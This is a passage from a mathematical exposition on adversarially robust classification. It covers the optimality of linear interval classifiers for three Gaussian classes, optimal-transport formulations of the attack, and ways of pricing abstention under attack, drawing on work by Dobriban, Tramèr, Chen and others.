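The zero class needs an extra step because its error region has two parts, the negative region and the positive region. Write N and P for these regions of f, and N′ and P′ for the half-spaces that replace them. All probabilities in the following chain are for the zero class:

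Pr{ within ε of N′ or P′ } ≤ Pr{ within ε of N′ } + Pr{ within ε of P′ }

≤ Pr{ within ε of N } + Pr{ within ε of P }

= Pr{ within ε of N or P }

The top line holds because the sum of two events' probabilities is at least the probability that either occurs. The middle line holds because the half-spaces start with no more of the zero class than N and P, and grow no faster. The equality at the bottom holds if N and P are more than 2ε apart, because then no input lies within ε of both and the sum counts nothing twice. If f never outputs "zero", this chain is unnecessary, because f misclassifies the whole zero class.

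The linear interval classifier's robust error is therefore no higher than f's on any of the three classes. So the best linear interval classifier is the best ignore/separate classifier, for any class shares and any spacing of the means that satisfies the conditions of the three-class theorem. Because the comparison holds for each class separately, some linear interval classifier is still best if errors on one class count more than errors on another.

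The family leaves out classifiers that sometimes answer "zero" but have negative and positive points within 2ε of each other. Closing the slab improves any linear interval classifier of this kind. A nonlinear classifier, however, may have a wide, useful "zero" region in one place and a direct border between "negative" and "positive" in another. Closing the useful region could make the classifier worse, so the same argument doesn't rule out these classifiers.

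### A classifier that no slab can match

Dobriban and colleagues show with an example that their method can't cover all classifiers. The class means are −1, 0 and 1, the budget is 0.3, and the zero class makes up half the data, with a quarter in each outer class. The classifier in the example outputs "negative" below 1, "positive" from 1 to 2.15, "zero" from 2.15 to 4, and "positive" again above 4.

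| Classifier | Robust error, negatives | Robust error, zero class | Robust error, positives | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four pieces | 0.045 | 0.993 | 0.815 | 0.711 |
| Best linear interval classifier | 0.937 | 0.053 | 0.937 | 0.495 |

The class errors in the bottom row come from a new calculation. The paper gives the other figures.

No linear interval classifier matches the four-piece classifier on all three classes at once. To do as well on the negative class, it needs a lower threshold of at least 1.000, and to do as well on the positive class, it needs an upper threshold of at most 1.597. The slab is then at most 0.597 wide, short of the 0.6 it needs to protect any of the zero class. Its zero-class error is therefore 100%, while the four-piece classifier protects 0.7% of that class.

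The equality in the chain of inequalities does not hold, because the sum counts some inputs twice. The negative and positive regions touch at 1, so inputs between 0.7 and 1.3 lie within ε of both. These inputs make up about 15% of the zero class (calculated).

The example rules out a proof that works class by class, so a proof for all classifiers has to use the class shares and compare total risks. The example does not contradict the theorem, because the four-piece classifier has a much higher robust risk than the best linear interval classifier. Even the constant answer "zero" has a lower robust risk than the four-piece classifier, at 0.5.

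### When the zero class is rare

A different method covers every classifier, but only for some class proportions. Dan and colleagues had used it for two classes. It replaces the adversary, who responds to each input and classifier, with one who always makes the same move.

Suppose this simpler adversary shifts every positive input left by ε and every negative input right by ε, and leaves the zero class alone. These shifts are within the budget, so the robust risk of any classifier is at least its error rate against them. That error rate equals the classifier's standard risk in a shifted problem with means at λ− + ε, 0 and λ+ − ε. The Bayes risk of the shifted problem is therefore a lower bound on the robust risk of every classifier in the original problem.

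When the zero class is rare enough, the Bayes classifier for the shifted problem attains the lower bound. In that case it never predicts "zero", and its threshold is the same as the ignore candidate's. A real adversary can do no more damage to it than the fixed shifts do, because the classifier misclassifies the entire zero class even without an attack, and the shifts are the worst attack on the other two classes. Its robust risk therefore equals the lower bound, so no classifier of any shape can do better.

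Dobriban and colleagues show that this works when π0 is at most α̂√(π−π+), where

α̂ = exp{ −(λ+ − ε)(|λ−| − ε)/2 − (λ+ + λ−)/(λ+ − λ− − 2ε) · ln γ }

This is the cutoff for a problem with no adversary and each outer mean moved inwards by ε. For means at −1, 0 and 1 and equally common outer classes, it simplifies to exp(−(1 − ε)²/2). The table compares the zero-class shares that the proof covers with the cutoff at which the best linear interval classifier starts to predict "zero" (calculated).

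| Budget ε | Proof covers zero-class shares up to | Cutoff for ignoring the zero class |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25.0% | 34.0% |
| 0.2 | 26.6% | 38.9% |
| 0.3 | 28.1% | 41.5% |
| 0.4 | 29.5% | 42.0% |

The proof leaves a wide range of cases uncovered, including every case in which the best classifier uses all three answers. Even the example with shares of 35%, 30% and 35% and a budget of 0.4 is just outside the range it covers.

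Dobriban and colleagues show that a better choice of shifts could not extend the proof in general. Their example has three equally common classes with means at −1, 0 and 1, and a budget of 0.3. For the method to succeed, shifting each mean by at most 0.3 would have to produce a problem whose Bayes risk equals the lowest robust risk. They show that the Bayes risk after any such shift is at most about 0.491.

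They compare this bound with the mistaken robust risk of 0.56, which still appears in the journal manuscript by Dobriban and colleagues. The correct value, 0.495, is only 0.003 above the bound, but the conclusion still holds. The actual margin is slightly larger, about 0.009, because the highest Bayes risk that any allowed shift can produce is 0.486, with the outer means at −0.7 and 0.7 and the zero mean moved by 0.3 to either side (calculated).

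The zero class causes the difficulty. An adversary attacks a positive input by pushing it left, so shifting the whole positive class left imitates the attack perfectly. Zero-class inputs have a threshold on each side, and the adversary pushes some of them left and others right. Shifting the mean of the zero class doesn't imitate this attack because it moves every input in the same direction.

### The conjecture and a direct argument

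Dobriban and colleagues conjecture that no classifier does better than the best linear interval classifier in their three-class model. They call the conjecture natural but surprisingly hard to prove, and they also state in the journal manuscript that no proof is known.

The following argument is not in either version. It has not been scrutinized like a published proof, but it is short enough to check by hand. It compares total risks, so the four-piece example does not undermine it.

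The problem reduces to one dimension because the coordinates perpendicular to the line of means have the same distribution in every class and are independent of the position t. When their values are fixed, any classifier becomes a rule on a line, and an adversary who moves inputs only along that line causes at least as much error as the best one-dimensional rule would suffer. Averaging over the other coordinates shows that no classifier in many dimensions has a lower robust risk than the best rule on a line.

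On the line, an input is safe if the classifier gives its true class at every point within ε. The core of a class is the set of points where inputs of that class are safe. Cores of different classes must be at least 2ε apart, because otherwise the classifier would have to give two classes at the same point. So the task is to place labelled intervals on the line, with gaps of at least 2ε between different labels, so that an input is as likely as possible to fall in an interval labelled with its true class. Every change of label requires a gap, so any bounded stretch of the line contains finitely many intervals, and the far tails have negligible probability.

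Now suppose that two neighbouring intervals are in the wrong order, with a positive interval to the left of a zero interval. Let b be the right end of the positive interval, so that the zero interval starts at b + 2ε. Sliding the gap slightly to the right gains positive inputs at b and loses zero-class inputs at b + 2ε. The ratio of gain to loss is

π+ · φ(b − λ+) / ( π0 · φ(b + 2ε) )

where φ is the standard Gaussian density. Apart from a constant factor, this ratio equals exp{(λ+ + 2ε)b}, so it rises steadily as b moves right. The captured probability can therefore fall and then rise as the gap slides, but it can't rise and then fall. Its highest value lies at one end of the range, where one of the two intervals has disappeared. Removing that interval, and giving its space to the other, never increases the robust risk.

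The same calculation applies to any two classes in the wrong order, with the distance between their means in the exponent. We can repeat the step, merging neighbours that have the same label, until no pair is out of order. This leaves at most one interval per class, in the order negative, zero, positive. The result is a linear interval classifier, possibly with an answer missing, and the three-class theorem identifies the best such classifier.

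In the four-piece example, a positive interval lies to the left of a zero interval. Removing the "zero" region and answering "positive" everywhere above 1 lowers the robust risk from 0.711 to 0.666 (calculated), so the four-piece classifier can't be optimal. The new classifier is still far from optimal because it never predicts a very common class.

The argument also works for more than three Gaussian classes on a line if they have equal variance. With unequal variances, the ratio of gain to loss may rise in one part of the line and fall in another, and the best classifier may assign two separate intervals to the same class.

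### Means that do not lie on a line

If three means form a triangle, the classes have no left-to-right order and the exchange argument no longer applies. Dobriban and colleagues do not expect linear interval classifiers to be optimal for such arrangements. They make a conjecture for the most symmetric one, three equally common classes with means at the corners of an equilateral triangle. They expect the Bayes classifier, which chooses the nearest mean, to be the robust optimum as well. (The printed formula selects the farthest mean, evidently by mistake.)

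Neither of their methods proves it. The nearest-mean regions are wedges, so isoperimetry for half-spaces does not apply directly. Shifting the means towards the centre reproduces the robust risk of the nearest-mean rule only if each mean moves by ε/sin(60°), or about 1.15ε, which exceeds the budget.

Dropping a class is the obvious alternative to test, because on a line it often gives a lower robust risk than keeping all three. In the triangle, at every budget below half the distance between two means, the nearest-mean rule has a lower robust risk than the best rule that drops one class. For example, with means at distance 1 from the centre and a budget of 0.3, the risk is 0.425 for the nearest-mean rule and 0.524 for the best rule that drops a class (calculated). When the budget exceeds half the distance between two means, a constant answer is better than the nearest-mean rule, so the conjecture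 needs a restriction on the budget that its statement omits.

Dobriban and colleagues extend the conjecture to equally common classes at the corners of any regular polygon, but the extended conjecture fails for a square with means at distance 1 from the centre and a budget of 0.6. Neighbouring means are 1.41 apart, so the budget is still below half the smallest distance between means. The nearest-mean rule has a robust risk of 0.706. A rule that separates two opposite corners and gets the other two classes entirely wrong has a lower robust risk, 0.672 (calculated).

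When four classes sit at the corners of a square, dropping two opposite classes leaves an easier problem, because the remaining two are farther apart than neighbouring corners. A classifier drops the middle class on a line for the same reason. In an equilateral triangle all pairs are equally far apart, so dropping a class brings no such gain.

### Treating the attack as a transport problem

*The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification* (García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim, 2022) gives a general method for distributions without this much symmetry. Optimal transport studies how to move one distribution onto another with the smallest total penalty. To match a perturbation budget of ε, moves of at most ε have no penalty and longer moves are impossible. An input keeps its true class when it moves.

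After the adversary has moved the inputs, the best classifier chooses the class with the most probability at each point. Its accuracy is the sum of these largest probabilities over all points. The adversary minimizes this sum by moving inputs from different classes to the same points. If equal amounts of three classes end up at one point, the classifier can get only a third of them right.

García Trillos and colleagues allow classifiers that assign a probability to each answer instead of always giving the same one. They prove that the smallest total the adversary can achieve equals the highest robust accuracy of any such classifier. If an attack and a classifier reach the same value, both are therefore optimal. With K classes, the adversary only has to consider groups of K or fewer inputs, so the search for an optimal attack can be split into small pieces. For two classes these groups are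 pairs, as in the earlier work of Bhagoji and colleagues.

Unlike shifting means, the method lets the adversary move inputs of the same class in different directions, which is needed in the example with three equally common classes and a budget of 0.3. The adversary can move the outer classes inwards by 0.3 and spread zero-class inputs outwards from the centre, none by more than 0.3, so that the zero class is nowhere the most common (calculated). The zero class then adds nothing to the best achievable accuracy, which is at most 0.505. No classifier can therefore have a robust risk below 0.495, and a single threshold at zero achieves it. Shifting the means alone could prove a lower bound of only 0.486.

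This generality requires a lot of computation. With a thousand training inputs in each of three classes, there are a billion possible groups of three, although the budget rules out any group whose members are too far apart for the adversary to move them to the same point. A solution for a finite training set also applies only to those inputs, whereas the formulas for Gaussian classes apply to the whole distribution.

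Allowing random answers can meaningfully raise robust accuracy once there are three classes. Consider three equally common inputs, one from each class, at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of 1.9ε. The adversary can move any two of them to the same point, but not all three. A classifier with fixed answers gives only one label at each point, so it must get at least one input of each pair wrong at the point where they meet. At most one of the three inputs can therefore be safe, and the robust accuracy is at most one third.

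If the classifier instead chooses at random between the two possible classes at each meeting point, and the adversary can't predict the choice, every input gets the right answer at least half the time. The robust accuracy then rises to one half (calculated). Randomising never brings such a gain with two classes. The conjecture for the triangle of Gaussian classes covers only classifiers that give fixed answers, so even a proof of it wouldn't settle whether a randomised classifier could do better.

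## Abstaining as an output and three ways to charge for it

When the slab between two classes is used for abstaining rather than for a middle class, its value depends on the penalty for each abstention. Researchers have penalized abstaining in several ways, and the best slab differs greatly between them.

The simplest problem for comparing the three ways of charging for abstention has two equally common Gaussian classes with variance one and means at −m and m. Without an abstain option, the midpoint threshold minimises both standard and robust risk, so any trade-off between the two comes from adding the option. The general definitions and theorems below come from the papers named with them. The slab formulas for Gaussian classes are new calculations, most of which rely on the two-class theorem.

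### Chow's rule

Chow (1957) treated machine reading of printed characters as a statistical decision problem. He gave separate weights to errors, rejections and correct recognitions, and looked for the system with the lowest average loss. In the usual modern scaling, a correct answer has a loss of 0, a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and an abstention has a loss of c.

If a classifier names the most probable class for an input x, its expected loss is the chance that this class is wrong. If it abstains, its loss is c. It should therefore abstain exactly when the chance of error exceeds c, which is Chow's rule. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) also states the rule for other loss functions, with the expected loss at x in place of the chance of error.

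With two classes, the more probable one has at most a one-half chance of being wrong, so abstaining at a cost c of one half or more is never better than predicting that class. For smaller c, *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states the rule in terms of the probability p that the input is positive. The classifier answers "positive" if p is above 1 − c and "negative" if p is below c, and it abstains in between. With c = 0.2, it answers "positive" whether p is 0.88 or 0.96, because both exceed 0.8. The classifier therefore only needs to determine whether p is above 1 − c and whether it is below c.

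For the Gaussian classes, an input at position t > 0 is negative with probability 1/(1 + exp(2mt)). This exceeds c as long as t is below

h = ln((1 − c)/c) / (2m)

The best slab without an adversary therefore runs from −h to h. For m = 1 and c = 0.2, h is 0.693. The classifier abstains on 33% of clean inputs and gets 4.5% wrong, compared with 16% for the midpoint threshold.

### A fixed price, attacked or not

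*ATRO* (Kato, Cui and Fukuhara, 2020) extends Chow's costs to inputs under attack. An abstention costs c, between 0 and one half, whether or not the adversary has changed the input. The adversary picks the allowed perturbation with the highest cost, and the classifier should minimise the average of these worst-case costs. The paper uses an ℓ∞ budget, which in one dimension is the same as the ℓ2 budget used here.

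Take a slab from −h to h and a positive input at t. The adversary's best move is to push the input left to t − ε. The cost is then 0 if the input still lies to the right of the slab, c if it lands inside, and 1 if it comes out on the far side. Put differently, falling below the upper boundary costs c, and falling below the lower boundary as well costs a further 1 − c. The average cost is

c · Pr{ t ≤ h + ε, given positive } + (1 − c) · Pr{ t ≤ −h + ε, given positive }

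and by symmetry the negative class has the same average.

Now sort these costs by boundary instead of by class. At the upper boundary, a positive input that ends up below it costs c. A negative input that ends up above it costs 1 − c, on top of the c it already incurred at the lower boundary. These are the costs of an ordinary two-class problem in which the positive class has a share of c and the negative class a share of 1 − c. The lower boundary gives the mirror image. A balanced problem with an abstain option is therefore two unbalanced problems joined together, and the two-class theorem solves each of them:

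h = ln((1 − c)/c) / (2(m − ε))

This is Chow's half-width with m reduced to m − ε. No classifier of another shape has a lower worst-case cost. Any abstaining classifier combines two yes-or-no classifiers, one that separates "positive" from everything else and one that does the same for "negative", and the theorem limits how well each can do.

The trade-off arises because unequal shares move the robust threshold away from the Bayes threshold, which here moves both boundaries outwards. For m = 1, c = 0.2 and ε = 0.5, the half-width doubles from 0.693 to 1.386. These values are the two thresholds from the earlier example with a positive share of 0.2, and the costs equal that example's risks.

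| Classifier | Clean: correct | Clean: abstains | Clean: wrong | Clean cost | Attacked: correct | Attacked: abstains | Attacked: wrong | Attacked cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never abstains | 84.1% | 0% | 15.9% | 0.159 | 69.1% | 0% | 30.9% | 0.309 |
| Chow's slab, ±0.693 | 62.1% | 33.4% | 4.5% | 0.112 | 42.3% | 46.0% | 11.6% | 0.208 |
| Robust slab, ±1.386 | 35.0% | 64.2% | 0.9% | 0.137 | 18.8% | 78.3% | 3.0% | 0.186 |
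| Always abstains | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.200 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.200 |

Replacing Chow's slab with the robust one changes both costs only slightly, but it changes the classifier's behaviour a great deal. The classifier now abstains on almost two thirds of clean inputs and correctly answers about one third. Its cost under attack is barely below that of abstaining on everything, which becomes the best policy once the budget reaches m.

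The slab has no minimum width, unlike the region of a zero class. As c approaches one half, it shrinks smoothly to nothing. With c = 0.45 and the same budget of 0.5, the best slab is 0.40 wide, so the adversary can push some inputs across it. The slab still helps because the adversary can push some other inputs only as far as the slab, where the loss is 0.45 instead of 1.

Kato and colleagues also mention a weaker adversary, who can attack the classifier but not the decision to abstain. In the example, the cost of Chow's slab stays at 0.112 against this adversary, because every input that the classifier accepts lies more than 0.693 from the midpoint and a push of 0.5 cannot change its answer. The increase to 0.208 in the table therefore comes entirely from the adversary's influence on abstaining. The stronger adversary pushes some inputs that the classifier would have answered correctly into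 the slab, and pushes some that were in the slab out on the wrong side.

### Abstaining for free under attack

Papers on detecting adversarial inputs usually count differently. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, defines a robust risk with detection, also known as robust error with detection:

R_det(f, ε) = Pr{ f(x) ≠ y, or f(x + δ) is a wrong class for some δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }

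Abstaining on a clean input counts as a full error here because the output differs from y, while abstaining on a perturbed input carries no penalty. Penalizing clean abstentions rules out the classifier that abstains on everything.

With a slab from −h to h, a positive input at t causes an error in two cases. Either t is at most h, so that the classifier abstains or errs on the clean input, or t − ε is below −h, so that the adversary can push the input right through the slab. Together, these conditions mean that t lies below the larger of h and ε − h. A wider slab raises one of these numbers and lowers the other, and the best compromise makes them equal at h = ε/2. The slab is then exactly ε wide, and

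R_det = Φ(−(m − ε/2))

This is the robust risk of the midpoint threshold against an adversary with half the budget. For m = 1 and ε = 0.5, the robust error falls from 0.309 without an abstain option to 0.227 with one.

With abstentions counted as errors, the standard risk on clean inputs rises from 0.159 to 0.227. This equals the robust error because an adversary cannot move an input from the correct side across a slab of this width, so every remaining error already occurs on the clean input. The classifier now abstains on about 12% of clean inputs and misclassifies 11%, down from 16%.

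The halved budget also raises the point at which the inputs stop carrying any usable information, from ε = m without abstaining to ε = 2m with it. At m = 1 and ε = 1.2, every ordinary classifier has a robust risk of at least one half, while the slab has a robust error of 0.345.

The definition adds no extra penalty if an input fails both clean and under attack. In *Playing it Safe*, Laidlaw and Feizi (2019) count the two failures separately. Their natural error is the share of clean inputs that the classifier gets wrong or declines to answer, and their adversarial error is the share that an adversary can turn into wrong answers. They minimise the natural error plus λ times the adversarial error, where λ is the weight given to a successful attack.

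They also prove a theorem about any classifier that abstains within a distance γ of its decision boundary. Let F(γ) be the share of inputs whose distance from the boundary is less than γ, with distances on the wrong side counted as negative. The natural error is F(γ), and the adversarial error is at most F(ε − γ). Widening the abstain region therefore raises the natural error and lowers the bound on the adversarial error.

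For the Gaussian classes, F(γ) is Φ(γ − m), and the best half-width under their objective is

h = ε/2 + ln λ / (2m − ε)

as long as this is positive. Equal weights give the same slab as before. With m = 1, ε = 0.5 and λ = 4, the half-width grows to 1.17. The adversarial error drops to 4.7%, but the natural error reaches 57%. If λ is below about 0.69, no slab is worth its cost.

Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, use the same two errors. They show that when the boundary between the classes is fixed, enlarging the abstain region raises the error on clean inputs and lowers the error on perturbed inputs, whatever the region's shape and whatever the adversary does. They point out that the rise consists of extra abstentions, not extra mistakes. In the two-class trade-off with unequal shares, by contrast, the robust classifier gives more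 wrong answers on clean inputs.

### Turning a detector into a classifier

The formula for the free-abstention slab compares only slabs, so it leaves open whether another pattern of abstentions could do better. Tramèr settles this question with a much more general theorem. He calls a classifier that can abstain a detector. One can convert a detector with robust error β at budget ε into a classifier that never abstains, with robust risk at most β at budget ε/2 and standard risk no higher than the detector's.

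To label an input, the new classifier first runs the detector. If the detector outputs a class, the classifier returns it. If the detector abstains, the classifier searches within ε/2 of the input for a point that the detector accepts, and returns the detector's label for that point. If there is no such point, it guesses.

Suppose an adversary moves a clean input x by at most ε/2 and the new classifier then gives a wrong answer. There are three possible reasons:

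- The detector itself named a wrong class at the perturbed input.
- The search found a point with a wrong label. This point is at most ε/2 from the perturbed input, and so at most ε from x.
- The search found nothing. Then the detector abstains on x too, since x is within ε/2 of the perturbed input.

In each case the detector also fails on x under its own definition, so the new classifier fails only on inputs where the detector fails.

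In the slab example with ε = 0.5, an input at t = 0.1 is 0.15 from the positive region and 0.35 from the negative region. Only the positive region is within ε/2 = 0.25, so the construction outputs "positive". Repeating this for every input gives back the midpoint threshold. By the two-class theorem, no ordinary classifier has a robust risk below Φ(−(m − ε/2)) at budget ε/2, so no detector can have a lower robust error than that at budget ε. The slab of width ε achieves this bound and is therefore optimal among all abstaining classifiers.

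Tramèr compares the argument to error-correcting codes. A code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many, because detection requires valid messages to lie far enough apart.

He also proves the converse. An ordinary classifier that is robust at ε/2 becomes a detector with the same robust error at budget ε if it abstains whenever some point within ε/2 would get a different label. However, its standard risk can rise as high as the original classifier's robust risk. This happens with the midpoint threshold, whose robust risk at budget 0.25 is 0.227, the slab's standard risk given above.

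Finding the nearest accepted point is easy on a line. For a deep network, it requires searching a ball in thousands of dimensions, where the network's output can vary irregularly. Nobody knows how to solve this non-convex optimisation problem reliably, so the robust classifier that the theorem explicitly constructs may be far too slow to run.

Although nobody can run such a classifier, Tramèr uses it to test whether published claims are plausible. He compared the robustness claimed for 14 detectors with the best results for ordinary classifiers at half the budget. For 12 of them, the claim implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. One CIFAR-10 detector was reported to have 75% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 2.9, while the best ordinary classifier reached 30% at 1.45. Most of the 14 evaluations had tried only a few fixed attacks, and stronger ones later broke many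 of the detectors.

The theorem alone does not refute such claims, since Tramèr admits he cannot rule out a very slow but very robust classifier. He argues that this is unlikely because the construction needs no extra training data, only extra computation when it labels an input, and current evidence suggests that lack of data limits robustness more than lack of computation. For instance, adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, so the difficulty is generalizing to new images. This argument seems a reasonable ground for suspicion, but it is weaker than the theorem.

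Certified defences, whose robustness comes with a mathematical proof, give a cleaner comparison. In the results Tramèr collected for CIFAR-10, an ordinary classifier has a certified robust accuracy of 39% when the adversary may change each colour value by up to 4 steps out of 255, and 33% at 8 steps. A detector that runs efficiently reaches 37% at 8 steps. Abstaining without penalty therefore adds 4 percentage points at that budget, while the converse construction would add 6 with unlimited computation. The gain from halving the effective budget depends on how fast robust accuracy falls as the budget grows.

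### A price that depends on the size of the change

A rule that doesn't penalize abstention under attack encourages classifiers that abstain too readily. In the slab example, the classifier labels a clean input just outside the slab correctly, but a tiny perturbation makes it abstain. The robust error of 0.227 doesn't count these abstentions. An adversary with a budget of 0.5 can prevent a correct answer on 40% of inputs, compared with 31% if the classifier never abstains.

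*Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) reports an extreme case in a network trained on handwritten digits with a method called CCAT. The network abstained on only 1.8% of clean test images and had a robust accuracy with detection of 75.5% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4. Yet for 99.3% of the test images, some change of at most 0.02, a twentieth of the budget, made the network abstain.

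Their remedy is to make the price of an abstention depend on r, the distance by which the adversary has moved the input. The price is highest for a clean input and never rises as r grows, on the grounds that a classifier ought to cope with small changes but may be excused for giving up on large ones. They study two schedules in particular:

- The step price is 1 if r is at most a, and 0 beyond that. They write a as a fraction α of the budget, so a = αε.
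- The ramp price is (1 − r/ε) raised to a power, so it falls gradually from 1 on a clean input to 0 at the full budget.

For each input, the adversary chooses between causing a wrong answer, which has a loss of 1, and causing an abstention, which has a loss that depends on the perturbation distance. The total robust loss is the average over inputs of the largest loss the adversary can cause.

With the step penalty, the total robust loss is the probability that some change of length at most a prevents a correct answer, or that some change of length at most ε produces a wrong class. At a = 0 this is the robust error with detection, and at a = ε it is the ordinary robust risk. Chen and colleagues plot the loss for every α = a/ε between 0 and 1 as the curve of robust error. They prove that this curve determines the total robust loss for any penalty that falls from 1 to 0 and never rises as the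 change gets longer, so users who penalize abstentions differently can evaluate a classifier from the same curve. If the penalty falls along a straight line, for example, the loss is the average height of the curve.

The Gaussian calculation resembles the one for free abstention. A positive input at t causes an error if t − a ≤ h, because a small push brings it into the slab, or if t − ε < −h, because a large push takes it through. So t must exceed both h + a and ε − h. These are equal at h = (ε − a)/2, which gives

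slab width = ε − a, and robust error = Φ(−(m − (ε + a)/2))

The effective budget is (ε + a)/2, halfway between a, the largest change the classifier has to answer correctly, and ε, the largest change the adversary can make. For m = 1, ε = 0.5 and a = 0.25, the slab is 0.25 wide, the robust error is 0.266 and the standard risk is 0.191. Both the error and the risk fall between their values for free abstention and for no abstention.

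This agrees with the main theorem in the paper. Chen and colleagues start from any two-class classifier f* that never abstains, and let it abstain within δε of its decision boundary, for some δ between 0 and 1. They prove that the new classifier's error at α is at most the robust risk of f* at the budget

ε′ = max{ (α + δ)ε, (1 − δ)ε }

Choosing δ = (1 − α)/2 makes the two terms equal and gives ε′ = (ε + a)/2. With α = 0 and δ = 1/2, the theorem becomes Tramèr's converse construction.

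They show that the bound is tight for some distributions, but this does not prove that the slab is optimal for Gaussian classes. A short argument, which is not in the paper, does. Suppose a positive and a negative input are both safe under the step price. If they were at most ε + a apart, some point would lie within a of the positive input and within ε of the negative one. The classifier would have to answer "positive" there, since abstaining so close to the positive input is an error. But the adversary could move the negative input to that point, where "positive" would be the wrong answer. Safe inputs of opposite classes are therefore more than ε + a apart, so an ordinary classifier can get all of them right at budget (ε + a)/2. The two-class theorem limits how well any ordinary classifier can do at that budget, and the slab reaches this limit.

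Often nobody knows the exact price of abstaining when training the classifier, but the theorem shows that a fixed width can work for a range of prices. Suppose f* makes no errors on clean data and every input is at least 3ε/4 from its boundary. If the classifier abstains within ε/4 of the boundary, it answers correctly after any change up to ε/2 and never gives a wrong answer after a larger one. Its loss is zero for every step price with a up to ε/2. But if abstaining is penalized as much as an error for changes up to almost ε, the slab may increase the loss, because the adversary can push inputs into it from farther away than it could push them across the original boundary.

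The Gaussian example has the same problem under a ramp penalty that falls linearly. For m = 1 and ε = 0.5, the best symmetric slab is about 0.24 wide and lowers the loss from 0.309 to 0.288. The 0.5-wide slab, which is optimal when abstaining under attack carries no penalty, has a loss of 0.310, slightly worse than having no slab (calculated).

### Slab widths and where each price fits

The table gives the best widths for outer means at −1 and 1. For comparison, the last row has a real zero class, with 42% of the data, midway between two equally common outer classes.

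| Use of the slab | Price of an abstention | Best width | No adversary | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstaining | 0.2 in all cases | ln((1 − c)/c)/(m − ε) | 1.39 | 1.98 | 2.77 |
| Abstaining | 1 on clean inputs, free on perturbed ones | ε | 0 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Abstaining | 1 up to a = ε/2, free beyond | ε − a | 0 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Zero class | None: "zero" is a class | More than 2ε, or no slab | 1.74 | 2.85 | The whole line |

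The zero class needs a slab wider than 2ε because some of its own inputs have to stay inside the slab under attack. When abstaining under attack carries no penalty, no input has to stay inside, and a width of ε is enough to stop the adversary from moving an input from the correct side to the wrong one.

As the column without an adversary shows, two of the three costs penalize abstaining on a clean input as much as misclassifying it. They therefore give a classifier no reason to abstain on an input that is hard to classify even without tampering. Only the fixed cost does, which makes it the natural choice when every abstention goes to the same expensive fallback, such as a radiologist, who needs as long to read a tampered scan as an untouched one. *Towards Calibrated Losses for Adversarial Robust Reject Option Classification* (2024) also uses a fixed cost, and names medical diagnosis and finance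 as fields where a small cost for abstaining is better than a misclassification.

Leaving abstention under attack unpenalized makes sense when rejecting a tampered input harms only the person who tampered with it, as with a forged document or a malicious file. Laidlaw and Feizi instead give the examples of a diagnostic program that requests further tests and a self-driving car that comes to a controlled stop. Both outcomes are better than a wrong answer, but each still has drawbacks, and an attacker who can trigger them at will has achieved something.

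Chen and colleagues use a car that reads traffic signs to illustrate an abstention penalty that depends on the size of the alteration. If the car refuses to read a slightly altered speed-limit sign, a human may have to take over for no good reason, whereas a handover is easier to justify when the sign is badly defaced. The car sees only the altered sign and cannot tell how far it is from the original. The penalty can therefore guide where the designers put the abstention slab, but the car cannot apply it case by case on the road.

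## Choosing and learning where to abstain

When the two classes are known Gaussians, the best slab can be calculated from the distance between the means, the budget and the penalty for abstaining. The distributions of real data are not known, and the best abstain region may not be a slab, so a designer has to place the region by some rule or train a model to find it.

### What a larger abstain region costs

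Al Makdah and colleagues prove their trade-off for any two classes. A fixed boundary divides the inputs between the classes, and the classifier abstains on a region that can have any shape. As in Laidlaw and Feizi's work, abstaining on a clean input counts toward the natural error, but abstaining on a perturbed input does not count toward the adversarial error. Al Makdah and colleagues describe the adversary only by its effect, which is to replace each class's distribution with a perturbed one.

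Suppose the abstain region grows. Write B0 for the added part where the classifier used to answer "0", B1 for the added part where it used to answer "1", and p0 and p1 for the class shares. For a clean input x and a perturbed input x̃,

increase in natural error = p0 · Pr{ x in B0, given class 0 } + p1 · Pr{ x in B1, given class 1 }

decrease in adversarial error = p1 · Pr{ x̃ in B0, given class 1 } + p0 · Pr{ x̃ in B1, given class 0 }

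The first line counts clean inputs that the classifier used to answer correctly and now declines. The second counts perturbed inputs that it used to get wrong. Neither can be negative, which proves the theorem. (The printed proof attaches the wrong classes to the regions in the second line, but the sign comes out the same.)

Al Makdah and colleagues conclude that abstaining can improve robustness only by reducing performance on clean inputs. That conclusion needs more conditions than the theorem's wording suggests, among them that clean inputs fall in the added abstain region. If an empty gap separates the classes, abstaining inside the gap doesn't reduce clean performance and still catches every perturbed input that lands there.

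The theorem also applies only when one abstain region contains the other. For example, suppose two equally common Gaussian classes have means at −1 and 1, the boundary is at the midpoint, and an adversary shifts every input by 0.5 towards the other class. Without abstaining, the natural error is 0.159 and the adversarial error is 0.309. Abstaining between 1 and 1.5 changes them to 0.254 and 0.287, while abstaining between −0.2 and 0.2 changes them to 0.212 and 0.242 (calculated). Both errors are lower with the central region, so moving a badly placed region can reduce both.

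The same is true of a badly placed boundary. A threshold at 1 with no abstain region has a natural error of 0.261 and an adversarial error of 0.379. Moving the threshold to the midpoint and adding an abstain region of width 0.5 lowers both errors to 0.227 (calculated). Al Makdah and colleagues hold the boundary fixed throughout and leave open whether tuning the boundary and the region together would improve the trade-off.

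The most restrictive assumption is that the perturbed distributions stay the same when the abstain region grows, because a real adversary can respond to the change. In the Gaussian example, the region between 1 and 1.5 includes some negative inputs that the fixed shift moves there. An adversary who can choose any move of up to 0.5 sends those inputs to a nearby point outside the region, where the classifier still answers "positive". The adversarial error therefore stays at 0.309 while the natural error rises (calculated). Against such an adversary, abstaining protects an input only if the region covers every wrongly labelled point within reach. A weaker form of the theorem still holds, namely that a larger region never lowers the natural error and never raises the adversarial error.

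### Placing the region when the distributions are known

For inputs on a line, Al Makdah and colleagues look for the abstain region with the lowest adversarial error, subject to a cap on the natural error. They put an interval around each decision boundary and choose how far it extends on either side.

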